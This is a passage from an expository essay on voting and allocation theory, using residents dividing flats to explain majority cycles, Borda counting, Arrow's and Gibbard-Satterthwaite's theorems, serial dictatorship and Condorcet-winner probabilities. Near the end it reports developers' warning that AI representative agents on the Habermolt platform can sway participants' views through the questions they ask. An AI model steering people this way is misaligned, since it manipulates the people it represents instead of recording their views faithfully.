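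The chains also assume that residents compare only the two assignments in front of them. In the four-resident example, resident 3 voted for the first change and eventually got flat c back. If resident 3 had known all three votes in advance, they would have had no reason to support the first. But residents can look ahead only if they know the order of the votes, and choosing that order gives someone an advantage. The housing-board problem has no chair to choose it, so the residents would have to agree on who proposes the next challenger and when the voting ends, which would be another dispute about who gets which flat.

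### Assignments that lose at most half the time

More encouragingly, Brandt and colleagues show that every Pareto-optimal assignment is "semi-popular", meaning that it wins or ties at least half of its comparisons with all possible assignments.

The proof pairs each defeat of a Pareto-optimal assignment with a victory. If a rearrangement of the flats beats the assignment, everyone who gains from it takes a flat that another resident had. Reversing the rearrangement would give that other resident the gainer's old flat. The other resident must dislike this, since otherwise the two could have swapped and both gained, which Pareto-optimality rules out. The reverse therefore has at least as many losers as the rearrangement has gainers, so if a majority gains from the rearrangement, the original assignment beats the reverse. In the first example of this section, (a, b, c) loses to (c, a, b) but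 beats the reverse rearrangement, (b, c, a).

Since a serial dictatorship always produces a Pareto-optimal assignment, a group can easily find a semi-popular one. A challenger picked at random would have at most an even chance of beating it. The guarantee is much weaker against a discontented resident who searches for a winning challenger, because with ten residents, that person needs to find only one of up to 1,814,400 assignments that could still beat the current one.

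Connor, Langevin and colleagues (2025), in *The Popular Dimension of Matchings*, restore stability in another way. They prove that there is always a pair of assignments that no single assignment can beat, if each agent judges the pair by the better of its two items. When three residents rank the flats identically, (a, c, b) and (c, a, b) form such a pair. Residents 1 and 2 both count themselves as having flat a, and resident 3 has flat b. Only resident 3 could want a change, and only to get flat a, which the other two would oppose. But the pair is stable only because two residents count the same flat as theirs. The group still has to choose one of the two assignments, and residents 1 and 2 will disagree about which, though the dispute now involves two residents instead of three.

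### Lotteries that no other lottery beats

A group can also avoid cycles by choosing a lottery over complete assignments. A lottery is a mixed popular assignment if, compared with any other lottery, at least as many agents on average prefer its result as prefer the other's. Unlike a popular assignment, a mixed popular assignment always exists. Connor and colleagues trace this guarantee to work by Kreweras and Fishburn on lotteries in ordinary elections, and Brandt and colleagues note that an efficient method exists for finding one.

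When all three residents rank the flats identically, a lottery that gives (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a) a one-third chance each is a mixed popular assignment. Suppose someone proposes (a, b, c) instead. If the lottery draws (c, a, b), the draw beats the proposal 2 to 1. If it draws (b, c, a), the draw loses 2 to 1, and if it draws (a, b, c), the two are identical. On average, neither the lottery nor the proposal has an advantage. The other two assignments in the cycle do no better against the lottery, and the remaining three tie with everything it could draw. The lottery also gives each resident an equal chance of each flat.

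Unlike the draw in a random serial dictatorship, this lottery depends on the rankings, so somebody has to collect them first, and residents may have a reason to misreport. It is also unbeaten only until the draw. If the lottery produces (a, b, c), residents 2 and 3 would both prefer (c, a, b), and a new vote would overturn the result 2 to 1. A lottery can end the cycle only if the residents commit to the result before the draw.

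## Would a better voting rule solve the problem?

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. A rule that gives each alternative a score can't produce a cycle, because scores always form an order. But a rule that ends the cycle can still leave it undecided who gets flat a, or reward residents for lying about what they want.

### Merging the rankings

Borda counting awards points for each place in a ranking. With three flats, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a last place 1. If all three residents rank the flats a, b, c, then a scores 9, b scores 6 and c scores 3. The combined ranking matches everyone's own and would settle the matter if the residents were choosing one building to share, but it doesn't determine who gets flat a.

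If the three residents instead rank the flats a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, every flat scores 6. The merged list is then a three-way tie, even though all three residents can have their first choice. The residents need to decide who gets which flat, but the merged list only ranks the flats by popularity.

A better use of Borda's idea is to score complete assignments by adding up the points each resident gives the flat they are assigned. The table shows these scores for the mixed rankings from the first section, in which resident 1 ranks the flats a, b, c; resident 2 ranks them a, c, b; and resident 3 ranks them b, a, c.

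| Assignment | Score if all are honest | Score if resident 2 claims a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| (a, c, b) | 8 | 7 |
| (c, a, b) | 7 | 7 |
| (b, a, c) | 6 | 6 |
| (b, c, a) | 6 | 5 |
| (a, b, c) | 5 | 6 |
| (c, b, a) | 4 | 5 |

If everyone votes honestly, (a, c, b) wins, which is a good result because two residents get their first choice and one gets their second. But resident 2, who gets flat c, can force a tie by pretending to like c least. If a lottery breaks the tie, resident 2 has an even chance of getting a and otherwise still gets c, so lying can't leave resident 2 worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Borda is said to have answered this kind of objection by protesting that his scheme was meant for honest people.

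If all three residents have the same ranking, reporting it honestly wouldn't settle who gets what, because every assignment scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that when people's preferences can't be reconciled, an agent merging them may do better to say so than to return a group preference with undesirable properties. Here, the agent would at least be telling the residents that they need a tie-breaker.

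### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a satisfactory group ranking. His theorem, first published in 1950, allows ties in the rankings. It shows that with two or more people and at least three alternatives, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
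- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's preferences.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

Majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can cycle. Borda counting fails independence. In the table above, resident 2's lie doesn't change how anyone ranks (a, c, b) relative to (c, a, b), yet it turns an 8–7 win into a tie.

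Strictly speaking, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the housing-board problem, because its first condition requires a rule to handle rankings that no resident can have. There are 4,683 ways to rank six assignments if ties are allowed, but a resident who cares only about their own flat can have just six of these rankings, one for each ranking of the flats. Arrow accepted that a rule need not handle preferences that can't arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie, where a rule need not allow for anyone who wants a smaller piece.

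This exemption helps less than it might seem to. Majority voting still cycles when all the residents are selfish, as the identical rankings show. *Breaking Ties among Equals* (Feng and Coreno, 2024) also describes a result of Pycia and Ünver that resembles Arrow's theorem but applies to assignments. If a strategy-proof procedure always chooses as if it followed a strict group ranking that respects unanimity and independence, then the agents must pick in turn, or very nearly so, although earlier picks may determine who picks next.

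But a dictator is much less objectionable here than in an election. Suppose the group ranks assignments by resident 1's preferences, breaks ties by resident 2's, and so on. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except nondictatorship, and its top-ranked assignment is the one a serial dictatorship produces. Resident 1 counts as a dictator but is indifferent to who gets the other flats, so the other residents' preferences decide how those are assigned.

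### Is every strategy-proof rule a dictatorship?

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem in the 1970s about rules that choose a single winner. It applies when voters may submit any strict ranking and at least three alternatives can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite of the alternatives that can win.

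This theorem applies to choosing a shared building but not to assigning flats. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) notes that rewriting an assignment problem as a vote turns strict rankings of flats into rankings of assignments with ties. The strict rankings that the theorem requires therefore never arise. In *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, Root and Ahn (2020) call house allocation "almost the opposite" of ordinary voting, because no two agents can have the same object, whereas voters must all have the same one.

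Root and Ahn prove that every strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal procedure for two agents works as follows. Each agent names a favourite. If the two favourites are compatible, both agents get what they named. If they clash, the agent with priority in that particular clash gets their favourite, and the other gets the option they like best among those compatible with it. If either agent names the same favourite in two clashes, the same agent must have priority in both.

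Without this restriction, a resident could gain by lying. Suppose two residents are choosing a shared building, and the rule picks resident 1's favourite when the reported favourites are a and b, but resident 2's when they are a and c. Resident 1 names a, and resident 2 ranks the buildings b, c, a. If resident 2 honestly names b, the rule picks a, but by naming c instead, resident 2 can get c, which they prefer to a.

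With three buildings, the restriction links all the clashes. The clash between a and b shares a name with the clash between a and c, which shares one with the clash between b and c, and so on. One resident must therefore have priority in all of them, which makes that resident a dictator. With three flats, the residents clash only when both name the same flat, so a clash over flat a has no name in common with a clash over flat b. Resident 1 could therefore have priority for flat a and resident 2 for flats b and c, and neither would gain by lying.

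### Why the residents end up picking in turn

A group might object that such a procedure arbitrarily favours different people for different flats. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that a procedure for distributing unowned items is strategy-proof, neutral and non-bossy if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. A procedure is neutral if swapping two flats in everyone's rankings also swaps them in the result. It is non-bossy if no agent can change what others get without changing their own allocation.

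Neutrality rules out using a different priority order for each flat. Residents may have good reasons to reject this condition, for example if one flat has step-free access and one resident uses a wheelchair. But if nobody has a special claim to flat a, deciding who has priority for it restarts the original dispute.

Non-bossiness is less obviously desirable, but it prevents a subtle kind of manipulation. Suppose residents 1 and 2 pick first and second, and resident 3 picks before resident 4 only if residents 1 and 2 submitted identical rankings. This procedure is strategy-proof and neutral, because nobody can get a better flat by lying and the names of the flats don't matter. But resident 2 can decide who picks third without changing their own flat, which gives residents 3 and 4 a reason to lobby resident 2. Feng and Coreno note that a house allocation rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy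 exactly when it is safe from joint misreports by any group of agents.

Feng and Coreno require that, for any two residents, the same one always does better whenever both submit the same ranking. If there are as many flats as residents, serial dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that meet this condition. The result does not assume neutrality or non-bossiness.

Suppose resident 1 always does better than anyone who submits the same ranking, but resident 2 gets resident 1's favourite flat. If resident 2 submits resident 1's ranking instead, strategy-proofness means that resident 2 must still get that flat. Otherwise, if that ranking were resident 2's true one, resident 2 would gain by submitting the original ranking. But then resident 2 does better than resident 1 with the same ranking, which contradicts the assumption. Resident 1 must therefore get their favourite flat, and the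 same argument applies to the next resident in line.

Any other strategy-proof procedure must therefore treat at least one pair of residents inconsistently. When those two submit the same ranking, which of them does better varies from case to case. That might be acceptable if the residents have different claims to different flats, but otherwise they will find it hard to justify.

The results are more restrictive when agents receive several items each. *Who Picks First?* (2026) shows that the only procedures that then meet Svensson's conditions and avoid waste are those in which each agent takes their full quota in a single turn. If two residents rank four parking spaces identically and get two each, the first picker takes the best two. Alternating picks would be fairer but would give the residents a reason to misreport their preferences, a conflict that doesn't arise when each resident gets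 only one flat.

None of these theorems determines who should pick first, which under identical rankings is the whole dispute.

### An example of profitable lying

An alternative to picking in turn is the "naive Boston" procedure from the second section, which gives each flat to whoever ranks it highest. If several residents bid for the same flat in the same round, a lottery decides who gets it.

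Suppose all three residents rank the flats in the order a, b, c and value them at 10, 9 and 0. If everyone is honest, each resident has a one-third chance of getting each flat, for an average value of 19/3, or about 6.33. But if only one resident claims to like b best, that resident is certain to get it, which is worth 9. The other two then draw lots for a, and the loser gets c, so their average falls to 5.

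The total is 19 either way, so the liar's gain comes entirely from the honest residents. An honest resident can't gain by copying the lie, because if a second resident also lists b first, the two liars compete for b and average 4.5 each, while the remaining resident gets a for certain.

If nobody randomises, the outcome is stable only when exactly one resident lists b first. Each resident would like to be that person, so they disagree about who should lie. If they can't coordinate, each could list b first with probability 8/19, or about 42%. At that probability, listing a first and listing b first are equally good on average, so nobody has a reason to change. But everyone's average is then 6.33, the same as if they had all voted honestly.

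### What rankings leave out

A ranking shows which flat a resident prefers but not by how much. Suppose two residents both prefer flat a to flat b. The first values them at 10 and 9, and the second at 10 and 0. If the first resident gets a, the total value is 10 + 0 = 10. If the second gets a, it is 9 + 10 = 19. Both assignments are Pareto-optimal and the residents' rankings are identical, so no procedure that uses only the rankings can determine which assignment is better. A fair lottery between the two gives an average total of 14.5.

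The proportion lost can be much larger when there are more residents. Suppose each of 100 residents divides 100 points among 100 flats to show how much they value each one. The residents form ten groups of ten, and each group has a different favourite flat. In each group, one resident gives almost all their points to the favourite, while the other nine only slightly prefer it and give about one point to every flat.

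The best assignment gives every keen resident their favourite flat, for a total of about 10 × 100 + 90 = 1,090 points. If the keen resident is equally likely to be any member of the group, a procedure that uses only rankings has at most a one-in-ten chance of giving them the flat. So on average, at most one of the ten keen residents gets their favourite, and the total is at most about 190 points, or 17% of the best possible.

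In the same construction with n residents in √n groups, such a procedure can achieve at most about 2/√n of the best total when n is large. With 10,000 residents, that is about 2%. This limit applies even if everyone is honest and the procedure uses a lottery, because rankings don't show how strongly residents care. Typical losses need not be this large, since the example deliberately combines very keen residents with nearly indifferent ones.

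These totals assume that one resident's points can be compared with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Amartya Sen's argument that rankings alone carry too little information for good social decisions, at least when a planner is judging what would be best for everyone. Sen also showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's problem unless those strengths can be compared between people.

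Even if the residents accept such comparisons, they can exaggerate their preferences without penalty. The resident who values the flats at 10 and 9 can claim to value them at 10 and 0. Payments could make exaggeration expensive, but the residents have ruled them out.

### Do these problems arise often?

An impossibility theorem shows only that every rule of a certain kind fails for some rankings. A group could reasonably ignore those rankings if they were rare. This objection has some force for common choices, because some voting rules are much harder to manipulate than others. Researchers at Nokia simulated elections using film ratings from Netflix and checked whether any group of voters could gain by voting strategically. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, and similar rules were vulnerable in under 5% of elections. The figure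 was over 40% for two-round voting and over 80% for plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first places wins.

These figures concern groups choosing one film, so they don't show how often residents could gain by lying about flats. We can calculate this for three residents under the naive Boston procedure. Suppose everyone values their first, second and third choices at 10, 9 and 0, and a resident considering a lie knows how the other two rank the flats and expects them to be honest. Somebody can then gain by lying if and only if all three residents share a first choice. Under impartial culture, the chance of this is 1 in 9. If each resident independently has a 90% chance of ranking flat a first, it rises to 73%.

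Cycles are also rare in the smallest case. Under impartial culture, three residents have no popular assignment only if all three rankings are identical, which has a 1 in 36 chance. But a group of moderate size can't count on having a popular assignment. In the simulations by Abraham and colleagues described in the previous section, nearly half of the cases with ten agents had none, and no case with 100 agents had one.

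If the residents want honest reports and a consistent way to treat people with identical rankings, they can't use serial dictatorship only when rankings match and another rule the rest of the time. Under impartial culture, the chance that at least two of ten residents submit the same ranking is only about 1 in 80,000. Feng and Coreno's condition on equal treatment directly restricts only these cases, but together with strategy-proofness, it determines the result for all other rankings too.

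## When does a vote over a few alternatives succeed?

The impossibility theorems apply to choices among three or more alternatives, so a group might try voting on a shortlist, a small set of complete alternatives. With two alternatives, majority voting has none of the faults described so far. With more than two, the result depends on the number of alternatives, how the voters' rankings are related, and who wrote the shortlist.

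### Two alternatives

A vote between two alternatives can end only in a win for one of them or a tie, because a cycle needs at least three alternatives. Voters also gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. The only way to do so is to vote for the alternative they like less, which can only help that alternative win.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two alternatives that meets four conditions:

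- **Decisiveness:** the rule always gives a result, which may be a tie.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who casts which vote.
- **Neutrality:** it makes no difference which alternative is called x and which y.
- **Positive response:** if x is tied or ahead and a voter switches to x, then x wins.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each alternative matters. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie, because swapping the names x and y would leave the numbers unchanged. Positive response means that if one voter then switches to x, x wins, and further switches to x keep it the winner.

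*On the Robustness of Majority Rule* defends neutrality by arguing that a non-neutral rule has a built-in ranking of the alternatives, such as a bias towards the status quo.

Ties are common in small groups. If ten residents are each equally likely to prefer either of two buildings, they split 5–5 about a quarter of the time. An eleventh voter would prevent this. But in a vote between two assignments of flats, an odd number of residents doesn't rule out a tie, because anyone who would get the same flat in both is indifferent.

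May's theorem also doesn't help a group decide which two alternatives to compare. When three residents rank the flats identically, (c, a, b) beats (a, b, c), but it would have lost to (b, c, a) if that assignment had been on the list.

### How the chance of a winner falls as the list grows

A vote over three or more alternatives has a clear majority result if one of them is a Condorcet winner. The table shows how likely this is in a large group under two assumptions. In the "random rankings" row, voters rank the alternatives under impartial culture. In the "random assignments" row, all residents rank the flats identically, and the shortlist consists of complete assignments drawn at random.

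| Alternatives on the shortlist | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Random assignments, identical rankings of flats | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |

When voters rank three alternatives x, y and z at random, the chance that one of them beats both others is 0.91. Each alternative has an even chance of beating any one rival, so if x's results against y and z were independent, x would beat both with probability 1/4, and the chance that one of the three did so would be 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. The actual chance is higher because a voter who puts x above y has probably ranked x high, and so also puts x above z with probability 2/3. This raises the chance that x beats both to 0.304.

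Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the general formula for m alternatives and a large number of voters:

(m/√π) ∫ e^(−t²) (1 − Φ(t))^(m−1) dt

The integral runs over all values of t, which can be read as a measure of how low x ranks overall. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1 − Φ(t) is the chance that x beats one rival, given t. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that the result falls with each added alternative and tends to zero.

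The number of voters matters much less, provided that it is odd. With three alternatives, the chance of a Condorcet winner is 94% for three voters and approaches 91% as the number of voters grows. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance is noticeably lower for even numbers of voters. Direct calculation gives 58% for ten voters. Ties account for most of the difference, since the chance that at least one alternative is unbeaten is still above 91%.

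A small group may have to choose from a very long list, like the friends in Sauermann (2022) who are picking a holiday rental from a large website. The paper, *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, proves that with 2k − 1 voters and m alternatives, the chance of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture falls in proportion to m^(−(k−1)/k) as m grows. For three friends, k is 2 and the chance is about 2.78/√m, or roughly 3% with 10,000 rentals. For nine friends, the exponent is −4/5, so making the list ten times as long divides the chance of a winner by about six.

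Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, covers elections in which the number of voters and the number of alternatives, m, both grow. If the number of voters is much larger than m⁴, the chance of a Condorcet winner again tends to zero, at a rate close to 1/m. With ten alternatives, m⁴ is 10,000, so this result applies more to national electorates than to groups of residents. Pittel leaves open whether the condition can be relaxed.

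### Why assignments do worse than buildings

The numbers in the "random assignments" row fall faster because no assignment can be popular with everyone when the residents rank the flats identically. Residents can all rank the same building highly, but any assignment puts one of them in the best flat, one in the worst and the rest in between.

Among m assignments drawn at random, each is as likely to lose to any given rival as to beat it. Because every assignment distributes the same set of flats, an assignment's result against one rival is independent of its result against another. It therefore beats all m − 1 rivals with probability at most (1/2)^(m−1), and the chance that any of the m assignments beats all the others is at most m/2^(m−1). Ties are rare in a large group, so the chance approaches this bound.

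A badly chosen shortlist can be even worse. The three assignments in the earlier majority cycle, (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a), are rotations of one another. When all agents have the same ranking, a shortlist of these three never contains a Condorcet winner.

If the residents' rankings are independent and random, the same list does as well as any other list of three. Each resident gets a different flat in each rotation, so a random ranking of the flats produces a random ranking of the rotations. With three residents, the chance of a Condorcet winner is then 94%. A short list is therefore not enough unless the residents also want different things, which is when they least need a vote.

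### What impartial culture leaves out

Real voters rarely rank alternatives at random. Sauermann notes that some holiday rentals are better than others, which makes a Condorcet winner much more likely and explains why friends usually find a place to stay.

Caizergues and colleagues use the Mallows model, in which voters' rankings cluster around a shared reference ranking. A ranking's probability falls by a fixed factor for each swap of neighbouring alternatives needed to reach it from the reference. If there are three alternatives and each swap halves the probability, a voter prefers the reference favourite to the second alternative with probability 2/3 and to the third with probability 0.76. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the favourite is the Condorcet winner tends to 1, and the probability that the last alternative in the reference ranking wins falls exponentially.

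In a very large group, even a slight lean in voters' preferences can determine whether a cycle occurs. *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism* (2001) shows that with three options, suitably systematic departures from impartial culture send the probability of a cycle to zero or, less typically, to one as the group grows. Under impartial culture, the expected margin in every comparison is zero, so chance decides the result. A lean adds a margin that grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. A cycle therefore becomes very unlikely if the leans are consistent with one another, and almost certain if voters on balance favour x over y, y over z and z over x.

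A Condorcet winner is least likely when each voter is equally likely to have any of the m rankings that start at a different point of one circular order, such as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. With three alternatives, the chance of a Condorcet winner is then 78% for three voters and 43% for nine, compared with 94% and 92% under impartial culture. Sauermann identifies this minimum, as do Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, and she disproves some authors' earlier view that impartial culture was the worst case.

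In the housing-board problem, three residents with identical tastes have exactly these rankings of the three rotations, though such rankings may seem contrived for political candidates or holiday rentals.

Real elections suggest that cycles are rare when many people vote on a common choice. In 883 three-candidate contests taken from ranked elections of the Electoral Reform Society, with at least 350 voters each, 0.7% had a cycle. Cycles were more common in smaller groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of the service's non-political elections with at least 10 votes, but in only 2% of those with at least 100. None of these voters were dividing flats among themselves, so the low figures don't carry over to assignments.

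### Requiring more than a majority

A group can rule out cycles altogether by making it harder to replace one alternative with another. Suppose a challenger needs at least q votes from n voters. Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, and Kenjiro Nakamura, in 1979, are the standard references for how large q must be. With m alternatives, cycles are impossible for all possible rankings exactly when

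q > n(m − 1)/m

In a cycle of m alternatives, each of the m steps has at least q supporters, so at most n − q voters fail to support it. No voter can support every step, because that would mean preferring an alternative to itself. So each of the n voters fails to support at least one step, which requires m(n − q) to be at least n. If q is above the threshold, m(n − q) is less than n, so the cycle cannot occur. A shorter cycle is also impossible, because it would need even more voters to withhold support at each step.

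If q is at or below the threshold, some rankings produce a cycle. The voters can split into m groups of at most n − q people, each opposing a different step of the cycle.

With ten voters, the required majority is 7 votes for a shortlist of three alternatives, 9 for five, and all 10 for ten. The table also gives the chance that a challenger gets enough votes if each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative.

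| Votes required out of ten | Longest list that can't cycle | Chance that a given challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 38% |
| 7 | 3 | 17% |
| 8 | 4 | 5% |
| 9 | 9 | 1% |
| 10 | Any length | 0.1% |

The drawback of the guarantee is that several alternatives may be unbeaten, in which case nothing changes. With five alternatives and a threshold of 9 votes, there is at most a 4.3% chance under impartial culture that any of the four challengers can replace the alternative the group starts from, so the starting point matters more than the vote. A tenants' association can start from its existing rules, but residents facing empty flats would first have to agree on a starting point.

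With three residents and the three rotations, the formula requires unanimity. No challenger gets more than two votes, so the group keeps whichever rotation it starts with.

A high threshold can also produce a definite result without making it fair. Suppose ten residents rank the flats identically, and the shortlist consists of five successive assignments from the cycle described earlier, in which every change wins by 9 votes to 1. The group moves from the first assignment to the fifth and stops there, because only four residents would gain from returning to the first. The resident with the best flat in the fifth assignment keeps it, but a shortlist starting elsewhere in the cycle would have favoured someone else.

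Nakamura's version also covers rules that treat voters unequally. A winning coalition is a group large or powerful enough to force a change. Cycles are impossible if there are fewer alternatives than the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. When 7 of 10 votes are required, each winning coalition can leave out up to three people, so it takes four coalitions for everyone to be left out of at least one, and cycles can't occur with three alternatives. If one resident belongs to every winning coalition, the coalitions always have a member in common, so cycles can't occur with any number of alternatives, but that resident can block any change.

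Giving people different powers doesn't avoid vetoes. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) considers rules that never produce cycles and that meet Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. If there are more alternatives than people, any such rule must let somebody veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. Like Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't strictly apply to selfish residents comparing assignments, but it shows that a group choosing from a long list of buildings can't avoid cycles without giving someone a veto.

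### Alternatives on a single scale

A group doesn't need a high threshold if its members' rankings have the right structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting works when the alternatives lie on one scale and preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction.

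Suppose five residents are choosing one building to share. Buildings a, b, c, d and e stand along a road. Building a is nearest to the town centre and building e is furthest away.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Resident 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| Resident 2 | a, b, c, d, e |
| Resident 3 | c, b, d, a, e |
| Resident 4 | d, e, c, b, a |
| Resident 5 | e, d, c, b, a |

If the residents line up by favourite building, resident 3 is in the middle, and that resident's favourite, c, beats each of the other buildings 3 to 2. Residents 3, 4 and 5 vote for c over a or b, and residents 1, 2 and 3 vote for it over d or e. If each resident had voted only for a favourite, a would have won with two votes, although three of the five residents rank it last or next to last.

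The same argument works for any odd number of voters, because the middle voter and everyone on one side of them form a majority against any move to the other side.

If the group agrees to choose the middle favourite, nobody gains by lying about their own. Resident 1 wants a building closer to the centre than c, but claiming an even stronger taste for the centre changes nothing, because their favourite is already on that side of the middle. Claiming to prefer d or e would move the result away from the centre. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that voters may submit any ranking.

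Single-peaked preferences are unlikely to arise by chance. Of the 120 possible rankings of five buildings, only 16 are single-peaked along a given road, so five residents with random rankings would all have single-peaked preferences about once in 24,000 times. For the pattern to hold, residents must judge the buildings mainly by one feature, such as distance or rent. If some also care about balconies, their rankings may not be single-peaked.

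With three alternatives, preferences are single-peaked if there is one alternative that nobody ranks last, since it can go in the middle of the scale. A group with such a compromise will have no majority cycle.

The three rotations fail this test. When everyone ranks the flats a, b, c, each rotation puts a different resident in flat c, so every rotation is somebody's last choice. A building halfway along the road can be a compromise that everyone tolerates, but there is no assignment halfway between resident 1 getting flat a and resident 2 getting it.

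### Deadlines and fallbacks

People sometimes agree because they all fear having no agreement. Suppose three residents each value flats a, b and c at 10, 9 and 2, and will lose all three flats to other applicants unless they settle by Friday. Because having no flat is worth 0, any assignment would beat deadlock by 3 votes to 0.

This shared wish gives the residents a reason to stop voting, but it doesn't determine which assignment they stop at. It also gives great power to anyone who can make the last proposal before the deadline. If resident 1 proposes (a, b, c) with no time left for a counter-proposal, resident 3 is better off accepting flat c than getting nothing.

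A known fallback limits that power. Suppose the residents will draw lots for the flats if no proposal succeeds. The lottery is worth (10 + 9 + 2)/3 = 7 to each of them. With only two alternatives, the proposal and the lottery, a vote can't cycle, and nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

The fallback protects everyone only if the vote must be unanimous. Residents 1 and 2 prefer (a, b, c) to the lottery, so a majority would pass it over resident 3's objection. If the vote must be unanimous, resident 3 can insist on the lottery. No other assignment could pass unanimously either, because each one puts somebody in flat c.

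Unanimity would be less of an obstacle if the residents had different tastes. When their first choices all differ, the assignment that gives everyone their favourite beats the lottery by 3 to 0. Requiring a unanimous vote, and using the lottery if the vote fails, therefore lets the group accept an assignment that benefits everyone. But the residents must agree on the fallback before they know whom it favours. If the fallback let the longest-standing tenant choose first, that tenant would have little reason to vote for anything else.

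### Who writes the shortlist?

Miller observes in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) that groups commonly propose to vote and let the majority rule. Someone still has to decide which alternatives the group will vote on. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, lists adding or deleting alternatives as one of three ways to manipulate a committee, along with misreporting preferences and changing the order of the votes.

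When everyone ranks the flats a, b, c, the three rotations form a voting cycle. Leaving out any one rotation breaks the cycle and determines which of the other two wins.

| Assignment left out | Winner of the vote | Who gets flat a |
|---|---|---|
| (c, a, b) | (a, b, c) | Resident 1 |
| (b, c, a) | (c, a, b) | Resident 2 |
| (a, b, c) | (b, c, a) | Resident 3 |

A resident who controls the list of alternatives can get the best flat by leaving out the one assignment that would beat their favourite. This can work even when everyone votes honestly in a fair majority vote between two alternatives.

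Manipulation is harder if the full list has a Condorcet winner, because that winner still beats every remaining alternative when others are deleted. To defeat it, someone would have to keep it off the list or add an alternative that beats it.

Under plurality voting, where each person names one alternative, adding an alternative that loses can still change the winner. Suppose six of ten residents prefer building a to building b, so a wins 6 to 4. Someone then adds a nearly identical building next to a, and three of a's six supporters switch to it. Building b now wins with four votes to three for each of the others, although a majority still prefers a to b. Comparing the buildings two at a time would prevent this, since b would lose to either of the others.

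Letting everyone propose an alternative prevents any one person from controlling the list, but it also makes the list longer. With ten proposals and random rankings, a large group has only a 51% chance of finding a Condorcet winner. If the proposals are random assignments and everyone ranks the flats identically, the chance is about 2%. Shortening the list would improve these odds, but whoever shortened it would again control which alternatives the group could vote on.

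*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) describes Habermolt, a public platform that gathers proposals in this way. Each participant has an AI agent that interviews them and records their views. The agents can see one another's arguments and propose statements the group might agree on. Every agent then ranks all the candidate statements, and the highest-ranked one wins. People can return to edit what their agent put forward, and the platform recalculates the result.

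The ranking algorithm always produces a winner, but Low and Duys report that the winners tend to be bland statements that nobody objects to and that may not be useful. They also warn that someone could game the system by sending in several agents or having an agent take a more extreme position. Agents can also influence the result before any vote through the questions they ask. In a discussion about banning social media for under-15s, asking a parent about children's mental health encourages support for a ban, while asking about state control encourages opposition. These are the developers' own reflections, not findings from a controlled test, but any system of delegated proposals would have to solve the problems they describe.

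Residents dividing flats couldn't settle on a bland compromise such as "everyone deserves a suitable home", because a complete assignment has to specify who gets flat c. Allowing revisions would also cause trouble, because whoever was assigned flat c would have every reason to reopen the vote. Low and Duys, by contrast, found it hard to get people to come back and correct their agents. If several agents can represent one resident, that resident gets more votes as well as more entries on the list.

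A group that trusts nobody to shorten the list could shorten it at random. With the three rotations, it could draw lots to drop one and then vote on the other two. Each rotation would win with probability 1/3, the same as if the group had skipped the vote and drawn the winner by lot.

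## What can settle the allocation without a vote on the outcome?

Residents who can't agree on an assignment by voting may still agree on a procedure and accept whatever assignment it produces. The simplest procedure is a lottery that sets the order in which residents pick, and Singapore sells public flats in a similar way. Residents can also divide up the chances of getting each flat, trade flats they already hold, or pay one another.

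### Drawing the picking order

In random serial dictatorship, the residents draw a picking order, with all n! orders equally likely, and then each in turn takes the flat they like best among those left.

When residents pick flats in a set order, the result is always Pareto-optimal, because any other assignment would make the earliest picker whose flat changes worse off. Everyone before this resident would keep the same flat, so the resident's new flat was still free when their turn came, and they chose one they liked better.

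Picking in turn is strategy-proof in every fixed order, so it is also strategy-proof before the draw, when residents don't know their places.

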